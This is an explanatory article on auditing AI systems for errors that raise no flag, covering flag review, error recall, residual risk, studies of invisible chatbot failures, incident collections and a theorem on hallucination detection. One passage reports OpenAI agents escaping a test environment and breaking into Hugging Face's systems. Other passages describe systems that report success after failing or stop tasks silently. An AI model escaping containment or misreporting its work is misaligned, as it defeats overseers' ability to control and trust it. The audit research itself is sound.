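# Auditing AI systems for errors they do not signal

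## What an output-based audit examines

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a methodical check of whether the system does what its developer or operator claims, or meets some standard. A qualified person or team gathers evidence, compares it with the claim or standard, and reports the result to people who cannot easily check for themselves, such as customers, regulators and insurers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two activities that an audit may combine. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation measures the properties of a system or the company behind it.

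Many AI audits are output-based: the auditor examines only what the system produces, including its answers, any reasoning it writes out, its confidence scores, its warnings and its logs. The auditor does not need access to the system's inner workings, which developers are often reluctant to give. This method works well for errors that produce a visible sign, such as a crash, an error message or a low confidence score. Wrong answers that look just like right ones are difficult to detect this way.

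### Who audits, and what they can read

People use the word "audit" loosely in this field. In aerospace it has a fairly strict meaning, which Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) summarise as three conditions in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. The auditors are independent outsiders, they follow a traceable process under a recognised standard, and they test at the level where the fault would arise. To check a claim about how the parts of an aircraft work together, for example, they must test the parts together. AI audits often lack independence, and their methods are unsettled. Of the 58 documents on auditing whole AI systems that Davis and colleagues reviewed, nearly two thirds proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one.

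Auditors differ mostly in how much access they have. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) put a company's own teams at one end of the range, with "white-box" access to the model, its training data and the process that produced it. Trusted outside auditors usually get less, such as documentation and some controlled testing, and regulators may get that or more. Academic researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users have only "black-box" access, which means they can submit inputs and examine the outputs. Internal teams have the most access, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that the public does not regard their audits as independent. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use.

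Outside auditors may get little access even when a company invites them. After autonomous agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, there was only one external investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes its terms. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked through seven questions that the parties had agreed on beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

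Goyal and colleagues order the possible evidence from a language model by depth: the text of the reply, then the probabilities the model assigned to its words, then the activity in its internal layers. An output-based audit examines only the first two.

An output-based audit starts with the model's answers, such as diagnoses, sums or loan decisions. Many models also write out their reasoning, and an auditor can check the steps. The auditor can also examine confidence, a number or phrase expressing how likely the answer is to be right. It may be a remark in the reply ("I am fairly sure") or a figure computed from the word probabilities. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) compute such a figure by giving a model its own answer and asking whether it is correct. Their score is the probability the model assigns to "yes" divided by the total it assigns to "yes" and "no".

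Logs record what the software did and when, but they are only as reliable as the code that writes them. In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) gives a typical example from AI-written code, a routine that returns the status "ok" after failing to save its data. Complaints come from users but usually end up in the same file as the logs. A flag is any signal from the system or a user that marks a particular case for review, such as low confidence, an error message or a complaint.

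### Checking against reference answers and reviewing flags

An auditor with this material can look for errors by two procedures, which are easy to confuse.

One procedure compares outputs with reference answers, which are judgements of what is correct made independently of the audited system. They may come from an answer key, a specialist's opinion or later events. Gulati and Wunder use this procedure on mathematics problems, scoring each final answer 1 if it matches the answer in the problem set and 0 if not. A fixed rule determines what counts as a match, so 0.5 and 1/2 can count as the same answer. Because every answer is scored, the error count is complete for that set of problems.

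The other procedure is to review flags. The reviewer opens only the cases that the system or its users marked, and decides whether each answer was wrong. Like scoring a test set, this requires a judgement about the right answer, but the system and its users select the cases instead of the auditor. An error rate calculated from flagged cases therefore applies only to those cases.

Auditors can still have good reasons to work from flags. Reference answers take time and money to produce, and Vadlamani and colleagues point out that they may arrive late or never once a system is in use. But an audit based on flags does not measure the whole system.

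Appeals over social media moderation show the danger of judging a system only by its contested decisions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes an independent body that settles disputes under the European Union's Digital Services Act, in cases that users bring about posts a platform removed or left up and accounts it suspended. In the year to March 2026, Courthouse News reported, the centre reviewed more than 1,400 cases in which platforms had refused to take down reported hate speech, and it overturned 70% of those decisions, which may have been made by staff or software. Each case reached the centre because someone thought the platform was wrong and contested its decision, so the 70% figure is not an error rate for moderation as a whole and gives no information about uncontested decisions.

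DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* recounts that in 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook wanted the company to publish its rate of reversals on appeal, but not as the only public measure of accuracy. They also asked for precision (the share of items marked as violations that are violations) and recall (the share of all violations that the system marks). Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although it already used them internally. Appeals alone cannot yield recall, because recall depends on the violations that nobody marked.

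### An audit required by law

An audit can also use outputs without looking for individual errors. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" within the past year. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, describes it as the first in the world to mandate and publish such audits for commercial products.

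The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) explains, with examples, how to calculate an impact ratio. The auditor normally takes data from the tool's past use and calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of these. The selection rate is the share of applicants in the group whom the tool moved forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In the department's main example, 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%) move forward, so the ratio for women is 0.979. Black men have a rate of 42.0% against 52.2% for white men, a ratio of 0.806. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

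None of these calculations tests whether the tool was right to pass or reject a given person. A lottery that passed 667 of the men and 555 of the women at random would produce the same table comparing the sexes. The department explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, that the law requires no specific action on the results, though anti-discrimination law still applies.

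This is a sensible use of outputs, because the law is about disparities between groups and outputs are good evidence of those. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and had an automated auditor estimate the gap between each one's average predictions for two groups. More queries and more computing power improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' internals did. But the aerospace condition about testing at the right level applies here too. A good impact ratio is evidence about groups, and an employer who cites it as proof that the tool picks good candidates is making a claim that nobody tested. Testing that claim would be hard, because the reference answer is how well each applicant would have done the job, and the employer never finds that out about the people it turned away.

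### A worked example: 10,000 answers

An invented example helps define the remaining terms. A system gives 10,000 answers, of which 800 are wrong. It flags 1,000 answers for review, and 500 of those are wrong. It delivers the other 9,000 without a flag, and 300 of those are wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| All answers | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

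When a system flags answers that fall below a certain confidence level, the usual test of its confidence is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so it can be high even when the system gives some wrong answers with high confidence. A system that assigned 50% confidence to each flagged answer and 97% to each of the rest would have nearly perfect calibration, since half of the flagged answers and 96.7% of the others are right. The 300 wrong answers among the others would still carry the same 97% confidence as the 8,700 right ones.

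The system could withhold doubtful answers instead of flagging them for review. Declining to answer because the answer is uncertain is called abstention. (A chatbot that will not explain how to make a poison is refusing because of policy, which is different.) Coverage is the share of cases that a system answers, which would be 90% here. Abstaining would withhold the 500 wrong answers among the flagged ones, but also 500 right ones, and the remaining 9,000 answers would contain the same 300 errors.

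Now let a reviewer go through all 1,000 flags and judge each one correctly. The review turns up 500 errors, which is a good return on the effort, since 1,000 answers picked at random would contain only about 80. Error recall is the share of all errors that a method selects for review, and it comes to 500 out of 800, or 62.5%. Residual risk is the error rate among the cases released without review, which is 300 out of 9,000, or 3.3%. Gulati and Wunder prove that each figure fixes the other once the overall error rate and the share of cases under review are given:

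residual risk = overall error rate × (1 − error recall) ÷ (1 − share reviewed)

With the numbers above, that is 0.08 × 0.375 ÷ 0.9, or about 3.3%. For one system and one review budget, reporting both error recall and residual risk therefore gives no more evidence than reporting either one. The distinction matters a good deal when comparing systems. A system with 80 errors in its 10,000 answers, the same number of flags and the same error recall would have a residual risk of about 0.33%, a tenth as high.

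The reviewer's notes record 10,000 answers, 1,000 flags and 500 confirmed errors. From these, the reviewer can tell that half of the flags pointed to real errors and that at least 5% of all answers were wrong. The reviewer can't calculate error recall or residual risk, because both depend on the number of errors among the unflagged answers. There were 300, but the notes would be the same if there were none or 3,000.

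## What it means for an error to be silent, and how common it is

An error is silent when its case has no flag, so whether it counts as silent depends on which flags the auditor can see. In the worked example above, the system gave 300 wrong answers with high confidence, and all 300 are silent if low confidence is the only flag. If users complained about 40 of them, an auditor who also reads complaints would count only 260 as silent.

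Published figures on silent errors are based on different signals. Some researchers check whether the user reacted and others check whether monitoring software raised an alert, so an error that is silent by one test can be obvious by the other.

### Five meanings of "silent"

| Meaning | Missing signal | Where the error may still show |
|---|---|---|
| The user does not react | A complaint, a correction or a repeated request | A contradiction in the transcript |
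| No alert fires | An error code, a failed test or an unusual delay | A user who gets no reply |
| Confidence is high | A low confidence score | A user who knows the right answer and objects |
| The system does not admit failure | A statement that the attempt failed | A log entry for the step that failed |
| The explanation leaves out a factor that swayed the decision | Any mention of that factor | A different decision when the factor changes |

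Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, call a failure invisible if something went wrong and the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In one conversation they reproduce, a user asked ChatGPT which US city had the most gun murders in 2019. ChatGPT named Baltimore, then gave 348 homicides for Baltimore and 492 for Chicago, most of them involving firearms in both cities. The user never objected, but a reader of the transcript could find the contradiction without looking up any crime figures.

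Users who do not react may still have noticed. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, worked with 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such a reply. The researchers tested whether software could pick out these messages from their wording. On their measure, random guessing would score 17.8%, and the best methods scored about 33%. One of the dissatisfied messages was the single word "SHORTER", sent after ChatGPT wrote an Instagram profile for a watch shop. A missing complaint can therefore mean that the user overlooked the problem or that the user saw it and moved on. (Dissatisfaction is also not the same as error, since people can dislike a correct answer.)

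When engineers call an error silent, they usually mean that no alert fired. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applies the term to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent fails silently if it stops before the task is done and no error or unusual delay reveals this. Most failures in that paper's collection are omissions. *FailureAtlas* (2026) explains why ordinary monitoring misses wrong content. The monitoring system records a success whenever a web request returns the status code 200, meaning "OK", within the time limit, even if the software between the user and the model dropped one of the user's messages and the model then made up an answer.

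An error can also be silent because software tests don't catch it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines a silent failure as one where an agent's work passes its unit tests but fails on security. It examined 1,030 records of agents at work, from seven agent frameworks, and confirmed 170 such failures, or about 17%.

The other three meanings concern what the system reports about itself. A wrong answer given with high confidence is often called an unknown unknown. A system can also fail at a task but report success instead of disclosing the failure. Finally, a hiring tool might respond to an applicant's name but mention only experience in its explanation, which hides the name's influence even when the decision is right.

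*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes failures in a personal-assistant system that Wu runs, and several of them show how these meanings differ. In one, the assistant saved notes in a file that the surrounding software reserved for control purposes. The file's contents made the model answer every message with a fixed code word, which the software removed before sending. The user got no replies for 13 hours, while every component worked as designed and no alert fired.

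In another incident, a daily digest failed two evenings in a row, and each time the operator received an alert that read "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The cause was an exhausted quota at the backup model provider, but three layers of software had each discarded part of that information. Wu counts the failure as silent because no usable signal reached a person, though a researcher who only asked whether an alert had fired would not.

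Wu also describes a component that could not find a file and fell back to a cruder mode for five days. It logged the fallback, but nobody read the entry. The error was silent to the operator, but an auditor who read the logs would have seen it.

### Errors with and without an internal trace

Some silent errors leave evidence inside the system that never reaches the output. In Wu's strangest case, a nightly job collected material from about 290 notes and passed it to a language model for a summary. An encoding fault caused some requests to fail, and the error messages ended up in the store meant for notes. The model used them to write a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the system sent it out as a routine digest. The fault was evident from the stored error messages but not from the digest. Wu's most important repair was a single redirection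 symbol in the code that kept error messages out of the data.

*HACK* (2025) sorts a model's wrong answers by whether the model holds the right information and how certain it is. A confident wrong answer is a "certainty misalignment" if the model holds the right information and an "uninformed guess" if it does not. Confidence scores alone cannot separate the two because they are high in both cases. *HACK* instead uses steering, which means altering the model's internal activity while it runs. If steering leads the model to the right answer, the paper takes this to mean that the model already held the information.

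A simpler test is to ask the model for the facts one at a time. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses questions that require a choice between a correct candidate and a distractor. It then tests the model separately on the fact that rules out the distractor and the fact that fits the correct candidate. One Claude configuration got both facts right for 76.34% of the questions but chose wrongly on 18.99% of those. These cases made up 60.66% of all its errors, while complete ignorance of the facts explained at most 5.50%.

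These results show that the model could produce the right facts. They do not show that anything in its internal state marked the answer as wrong when it gave it, which is a stronger claim. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that such a mark always exists. A model that has learned a strong link between Barack Obama and Chicago can use it to complete true sentences, but the same link can lead it to write that Obama was born there. If true and false statements come from the same internal process, the internal states may look alike. (The paper's own example of a true completion is that Obama studied in Chicago. In fact Obama taught there, and went to university in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

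The remedy depends on the kind of error. If the error leaves a trace, better logs, inspecting the model's internal activity, or training the model to report failures could reveal it. If the model can state the relevant facts separately, follow-up questions could expose a contradiction. But if the model has learned something false and nothing that contradicts it, the auditor needs a reference answer from another source.

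### Potts and Sudhof's count of invisible failures

The largest count of silent failures comes from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting the organisers publish their conversations without names. Potts and Sudhof labelled 100,000 of these conversations. Language models first tagged each conversation with signals such as a factual error, a correction by the user or an abandoned thread. A final model then used only these tags to decide whether there had been a failure and whether it was visible.

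A failure is visible under their definitions if the user noticed it and reacted, for instance by correcting the system, expressing frustration or restating the original request. It is mixed if the user caught some problems and missed others. The count found failures in 62,557 conversations:

| Kind of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
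| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |

Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into eight types, and one conversation can belong to several. The "confidence trap", where the system states something false with certainty and the user accepts it, is closest to what an auditor would call a silent error. In a "contradiction unravel", the system reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging the change. The system may also answer a different question from the one the user meant (a "silent mismatch"), wander off the subject ("drift") or repeat itself despite corrections (a "death spiral"). A user may leave without getting what they needed (a "walkaway") or get only part of it (a "partial recovery"). The last type, the "mystery failure", covers everything else.

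The 79% is a share of unsuccessful conversations, many of which contain no false statement. In one example, a teacher asked ChatGPT for 75 words of directions for the first meeting of a staff group, and it wrote generic advice that ran over the limit. The answer was poor, but it contained nothing to check against a reference.

#### How reliable the labels are

The overall failure rate depends heavily on the labelling method. In an earlier version of the study, a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled 18% of 168,563 WildChat conversations as containing a significant failure. In the current version, the figure is 63% for conversations from the same source. The share of failures that were invisible rose only from 78% to 79%, so it seems less sensitive to the labelling method, although its stability is partly due to the make-up of the data.

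Agreement between labellers is also weaker than it first appears. The study measures it with kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the label "invisible", kappa was 0.83 when labellers saw only the tags, but 0.46 when they saw only the transcripts. Labellers also disagreed about the tags, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors and 0.46 for false confidence. Labellers given the same tags will tend to reach the same verdict, whether or not the tags are right.

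The Baltimore conversation shows how this can go wrong. The labelling model tagged the first answer as false confidence with no hedging, although the next sentence included a warning that crime statistics vary by source. Potts and Sudhof treat the failure as invisible. But the user's last question, asking which city had the most homicides, nearly restates the original request, and the current definitions would count a restatement as a visible reaction.

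For the earlier version, the two researchers each read 100 transcripts and judged the labels to be high quality. But they could see the model's analysis as they read, so this was not an independent check.

#### Conversations in which nobody could object

About 63% of the conversations consist of one message and one reply. The user had no second turn to object in, so a failure in one of these conversations is almost certain to be invisible. Among conversations with more than one turn, the share of failures that are invisible falls to 50%.

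Potts and Sudhof's figures imply that single-turn conversations account for most invisible failures, although Potts and Sudhof reject that suggestion. If every single-turn failure is invisible, then all 13,189 visible and mixed failures come from longer conversations. They make up half of the failures there, so another 13,189 failures in longer conversations are invisible. The remaining 36,179 invisible failures come from single-turn conversations and make up 73% of all invisible failures.

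The better estimate of how often users let a failure pass when they could have objected is therefore 50% rather than 79%. It may still be too high, because a failure in the last reply of a long conversation has no later turn in which the user could object either. Even at 50%, an audit based on users' reactions would miss many failures.

#### Newer models and different users

ChatGPT has changed a lot since 2024, and Potts and Sudhof also tested models from 2026 on a smaller sample. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, also did the labelling, so it judged its own answers. Every conversation in this sample has a single turn, so the sample can't show how often users would notice a failure.

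The drop also casts some doubt on a forecast in the earlier version. Opus 4.6 had reviewed about 1,000 failures and judged that 94% would probably persist with a more capable model, because they arose from habits such as guessing what the user wants instead of asking. The samples differ, but a fall of more than three quarters suggests that better models avoid many of these failures.

Whether a failure is visible also depends on the user. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) labelled about 27,000 conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 and used a model to rate how skilfully each person used the system. Among the least skilled users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among the most skilled. Skilled users ran into more failures (in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24%), but they also set harder tasks. Part of the difference in visibility comes from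 the method, because users who question and refine the answers get higher skill ratings, and questioning and refining answers also makes failures visible.

Failures are also more visible in some subjects than in others. In the earlier version of the main study, visible failures were unusually common in software development, where many users are experts and can easily check whether code works. A sample of failures drawn from complaints therefore overrepresents demanding users and tasks that are easy to check.

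Potts and Sudhof also found in the follow-up that 4,335 of the 27,000 conversations, all of them before October 2024, used a template for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. The template had gone viral in 2023, and ChatGPT often failed to produce what its users had specified. Potts and Sudhof removed these conversations from most of their follow-up analyses, but the template was popular during the months the main study covers and may well have raised the failure rate there.

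### Failures that set off no alert

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collects 36 real public incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports, academic papers and the press. Nineteen of them (53%) were silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and somebody discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The collection also includes 14 composite incidents that Bajaj invented to fill out the categories, which are excluded from this percentage.

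An incident that came to light through complaints counts as silent under Bajaj's definition but would count as visible under Potts and Sudhof's. In March 2023, for example, developers noticed that GPT-4 had started to follow instructions differently and to write code in a different style, although OpenAI had announced no update. They reported this on forums about a week after the change began. Bajaj codes the incident as silent because no alert had fired.

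The share of failures that were silent varies widely by type. None of the four infrastructure failures, such as outages, was silent, compared with 8 of the 13 safety and compliance failures. All five evaluation failures were silent, but that follows from how Bajaj defines the category, as cases where the measuring system is broken. Excluding those five, 14 of the remaining 31 failures (45%) were silent.

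Bajaj assigned the labels alone. A second engineer labelled 20 of the incidents and agreed on every one, but only the type of failure was compared, not whether it was silent. Whether a failure was silent can be hard to judge. The paper opens with *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York attorney filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had made up, and presents it as a failure that no check caught, but the data table codes it as "delayed", not "silent". With only 36 incidents, recoding one case as silent would raise the share of silent failures by almost three percentage points.

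Wu examines a single system in more detail, an assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner through messaging apps. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automated indicator showed it was healthy. The incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks of its rules and settings, but a person reading the output discovered about 70% of the failures. Typically the owner noticed that a digest looked thin or had not arrived.

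Because of a mismatch in field names, 67 of the checks had been running empty code, which always passes. In the 60-day incident, backups to an external drive kept failing because the operating system denied access. The operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which the diagnosis process recorded as normal. Wu concluded that a diagnostic tool must distinguish between finding nothing and not having permission to look.

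Wu then reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the automated checks in place at the time could have caught them. They would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. In 12 cases, the original checks missed the problem because nobody had thought to test for anything like it. Even a long list of passed checks is therefore evidence only about the faults that somebody anticipated.

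Wu's numbers come from one system with an unusually attentive owner. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, operated the system, classified its failures and wrote the paper together, and no outsider checked the classification. The study also does not estimate how common silent failures are, because Wu left out every failure that the system signaled.

### What collections of known failures leave out

Bajaj's and Wu's collections include only incidents that somebody eventually discovered. Wu points out that the 22 incidents are failures that stopped being silent. Any failures still silent when the study ended are missing, and nobody knows how many there were.

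Counting only the failures that someone has found distorts the figures for how long failures last. Suppose that a new system develops two faults at the start of every week, one of which is found after two days and the other after 200. At the end of eight weeks, the record contains the eight short faults, and the eight long ones are still undetected. The average time to detection in the record is two days, while the true average is 101. Wu's longest incident, at 60 days, is likewise only the longest that anyone had found.

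The figures on discovery have the same weakness. People found about 70% of the failures in Wu's collection by reading output, but this does not mean that reading output finds 70% of silent failures. A human reader may miss a wrong figure in a well-written digest as easily as a test does. The near-zero share for unit tests understates how many failures they catch, as Wu acknowledges, because a failure that a test catches at once never becomes a silent incident.

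It is unclear whether Bajaj's 53% is too high or too low. The sample omits failures that nobody has discovered, which lowers the silent share. But it also omits most minor failures that set off an alert, which raises the share, since a brief outage that engineers fix within minutes rarely reaches a court or a newspaper. Bajaj acknowledges that public sources favour severe incidents, and suspects that evaluation failures in particular are undercounted. The 53% describes 36 publicised incidents and cannot serve as an estimate for AI systems in general.

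Potts and Sudhof avoid part of this problem by labelling every conversation in a sample, so their count could include failures that nobody had noticed. But a language model still had to detect each failure. If ChatGPT gave a false but plausible answer and the labelling models accepted it, the conversation was counted as a success. The risk is greatest where Opus 4.6 labelled its own answers, because if a model answers wrongly due to something false it has learned, the same falsehood is likely to affect its check. The failure rate of under 10% for newer models therefore leaves out an unknown number of these errors.

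## Why the system's own record cannot reveal every error

A better labelling model would overlook fewer errors. According to a short argument, though, no improvement in how an auditor reads the record can remove the problem completely:

1. The auditor sees only the system's record: its answers, stated reasoning, confidence scores, flags and logs.
2. A silent error leaves the same record as a correct answer.
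3. Any rule for judging records gives equal records the same verdict.
4. Therefore no rule applied to the record alone can separate silent errors from correct answers.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the premise about equal records needs some care. If the record includes the text of each answer, a silent error and a correct answer to a different question both lack a flag, but their records still differ, since one may give the date of a treaty and the other the dose of a drug. The argument becomes exact if the question and answer stay the same and only whether the answer is correct varies.

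### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose a museum uses an AI system to date old letters. The system dates one letter to 1843 with 97% confidence, mentions the handwriting and the paper, and raises no flag. The author may have written the letter in 1843, or in 1853 on old paper. In both cases, the system receives the same scan and produces the same output, and every other answer, score and log entry is the same.

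An audit rule takes the record as its input, so it must return the same verdict in both worlds. A verdict of "correct" misses the error in the second world, and a verdict of "wrong" raises a false alarm in the first. Choosing the verdict by coin toss doesn't help, because it would flag the letter equally often in both worlds. The museum could send every letter to a historian, who might find the true date in a postal register. That would catch the error, but the historian would be using evidence from outside the record.

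If the system is usually right about such letters, the museum can still reasonably guess that a given date is correct. But it can only know how often the system is right if somebody has dated some of the letters independently.

The two-worlds argument is also limited to answers whose truth depends on something beyond the text, such as when somebody wrote a letter or what disease a patient has. If a system answers that 17 × 24 = 418, the answer is wrong in every possible world, and an auditor who can multiply needs only the question and the answer to see this. A computer can check a formal proof step by step in the same way.

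### What a review of flags leaves undetermined

The same difficulty affects error rates. In the worked example, residual risk is the error rate among the unreviewed answers. Let N be the number of answers, e the overall error rate, R the error recall (the share of errors selected for review) and b the share of answers reviewed. The system makes e × N errors, and e × N × (1 − R) of them remain among the N × (1 − b) unreviewed answers. Dividing the remaining errors by the unreviewed answers cancels N and gives a residual risk of e × (1 − R) ÷ (1 − b).

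An auditor who has reviewed only the flags cannot use this formula. The 500 errors that the reviewer found in the worked example are 5% of all answers. That 5% is the overall error rate multiplied by the error recall, and the review does not reveal either factor. All of these cases fit the reviewer's notes equally well:

| Errors among the 9,000 unflagged answers | Overall error rate | Error recall | Residual risk |
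|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 300 | 8% | 62.5% | 3.3% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 14.3% | 33.3% |
| 9,000 | 95% | 5.3% | 100% |

Reviewing the flags more carefully would not narrow the range, since the reviewer in the example already judges every flagged answer correctly. The auditor needs one more figure, from any of the last three columns, to calculate the other two. The auditor could get it by checking a random sample of unflagged answers, or estimate it from the confidence scores if there is good reason to trust them.

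Gulati and Wunder also calculate how much a better way of choosing cases for review reduces residual risk. For a given set of answers and a given review budget, the reduction equals the gain in recall multiplied by e ÷ (1 − b). In the worked example, raising recall from 62.5% to 72.5% would cut residual risk from 3.3% to 2.4%. If the system made a tenth as many errors, the same gain would cut it by only a tenth as much. So even an auditor who knows that a new method finds a larger share of the errors needs the overall error rate to know how much residual risk has fallen.

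### A theorem about detecting false statements

Whether outside information solves the problem depends on the kind of information, as Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They study whether an algorithm can detect if a language model hallucinates, which means producing plausible but false statements. Even with an endless supply of true statements from outside, their detector fails for many sets of possibilities.

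#### The game

Karbasi and colleagues describe detection as a game between a detector and an adversary. Both know a list of possible worlds, which may be infinite. Each world is simply the set of statements that are true in it. (The literature calls these sets "languages", because the theory began with the learning of grammar.) The game goes as follows:

1. The adversary secretly picks one world from the list as the real one.
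2. The adversary also picks a set of statements to represent everything the AI system can produce.
3. The adversary reveals the true statements of the real world one at a time. The order is free and repeats are allowed, but every true statement must appear eventually.
4. After each statement, the detector may ask whether the system would produce particular statements, as long as the number of questions is finite. It then guesses whether the system hallucinates.

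The detector wins if its guesses are right from some point onwards. Nobody ever tells it whether a guess was right.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the game with whole numbers instead of statements. World 1 contains the multiples of 1, world 2 the multiples of 2, and so on. If the adversary picks world 2, the even numbers count as true. A system that produces the multiples of 4 then never hallucinates, because they are all even, but one that produces the multiples of 3 does, because some of them, such as 3 and 9, are odd.

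The detector could try to identify the real world by ruling out every world that lacks a number the adversary has revealed. It can rule out world 4 as soon as 6 appears. But it can never rule out world 1, which contains every whole number, because true statements can show only that a candidate world is too small, not too large.

With multiples there is a way round this, which Yamamoto, in *Learning from positive presentations*, a set of lecture slides, explains. The detector guesses the greatest common divisor of the numbers so far. If the adversary reveals 72, 48 and 60, the guesses are 72, 24 and 12. The guess can only fall a limited number of times, and it ends up at the right world. (Karbasi and colleagues remark that no detector exists for this list of worlds. That is a slip, since the list meets the condition in their own theorem.)

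#### Why detection is as hard as identifying the world

In 1967, E. Mark Gold introduced the problem of working out the real world from examples, known as identification in the limit. *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (2026) describes it as almost the same game, except that the learner must name the real world and, from some point on, be right every time. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector exists for a list of worlds if and only if such a learner exists for that list.

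One half of the proof turns a learner into a detector. The detector runs the learner and checks all possible statements in order for one that the system would produce but that is false in the world the learner currently identifies as real. Once the learner has settled on the real world, the detector will reach any such statement after a finite number of steps.

The other half turns a detector into a learner. The learner treats each candidate world as an AI system's output and runs the detector on it to check for false statements. It rules out a candidate that is too small when the adversary reveals a true statement the candidate lacks. A candidate that is too large contains false statements, so the detector eventually rejects it. The learner selects the first candidate on the list that passes both tests.

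In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which lists of worlds allow identification. Each world needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its true statements such that no strictly smaller world on the list contains all of them. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) compares this to a fingerprint. A learner that has seen a world's tell-tale can name that world without worrying that the real one is smaller. In the game with multiples, the number 12 is a tell-tale for world 12, because any world that contains 12 also contains every multiple of 12. (If the learner is a computer program, it also needs a procedure that produces the tell-tales.)

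Yamamoto also gives a list of worlds that fails the condition. It consists of one infinite set of statements and every finite set. The infinite world has no tell-tale, because any finite selection of its statements is a smaller world on the list. Yamamoto's proof is about learners, but the same construction makes a detector fail when the system produces every statement in the infinite set.

The adversary starts by repeating one true statement. It might be the only true statement, so the detector must eventually guess that the system hallucinates. The adversary then introduces a second true statement and repeats it until the detector makes the same guess again, then does the same with a third. If this continues forever, every statement in the infinite set turns out to be true, so the system never hallucinated, even though the detector guessed infinitely many times that it did.

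Many natural lists fail in this way. Angluin's condition does not hold even for the regular languages, which computer scientists regard as a simple family. These are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) describes Gold's results as excluding nearly every interesting collection that contains an infinite language.

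#### What labelled false statements change

Karbasi and colleagues then change one rule so that the adversary reveals every statement, true or false, and labels each one correctly. A detector then exists for every list of worlds. It guesses that the system hallucinates as soon as it finds a statement labeled "false" that the system would produce. Any such statement appears somewhere in the stream, so the detector will eventually reach it.

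Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training methods that use expert feedback. The result is less impressive as a detection method, because the labelled stream is a complete answer key and the detector only has to compare the system's statements with it. A real answer key covers a limited number of questions and contains some mistakes. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled false statements a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

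*Flood and Harvest* (2026) surveys work in which learners also see computational traces, which are records of the steps a machine takes to recognise a string. With traces, learners can identify much larger families of languages. This result does not extend to auditors who read a model's written reasoning. The traces are reliable because they come from the machine that defines which strings belong to the language, but a model's reasoning may contain the very error the auditor is looking for.

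#### How far the theorem applies to audits

The theorem concerns only whether the system ever produces a falsehood. Any large language model almost certainly does, and an auditor wants to know how often and where. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying an easier task, deciding whether the density of false statements exceeds some threshold, but they do not solve it.

The game also differs from a real audit in that nobody prompts the system, so the theorem treats it as a fixed set of statements and ignores which question each one answers. Karbasi and colleagues believe that their results extend to systems with prompts but have not proved it. The game also lets the adversary control the order of the examples, but they report that the results still hold when examples are drawn at random.

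Success "in the limit" is a strange standard for practical work. A detector that fails it may still be right most of the time. Even a detector that meets it may need more examples than anyone could collect, and it cannot determine when its guesses have become reliable.

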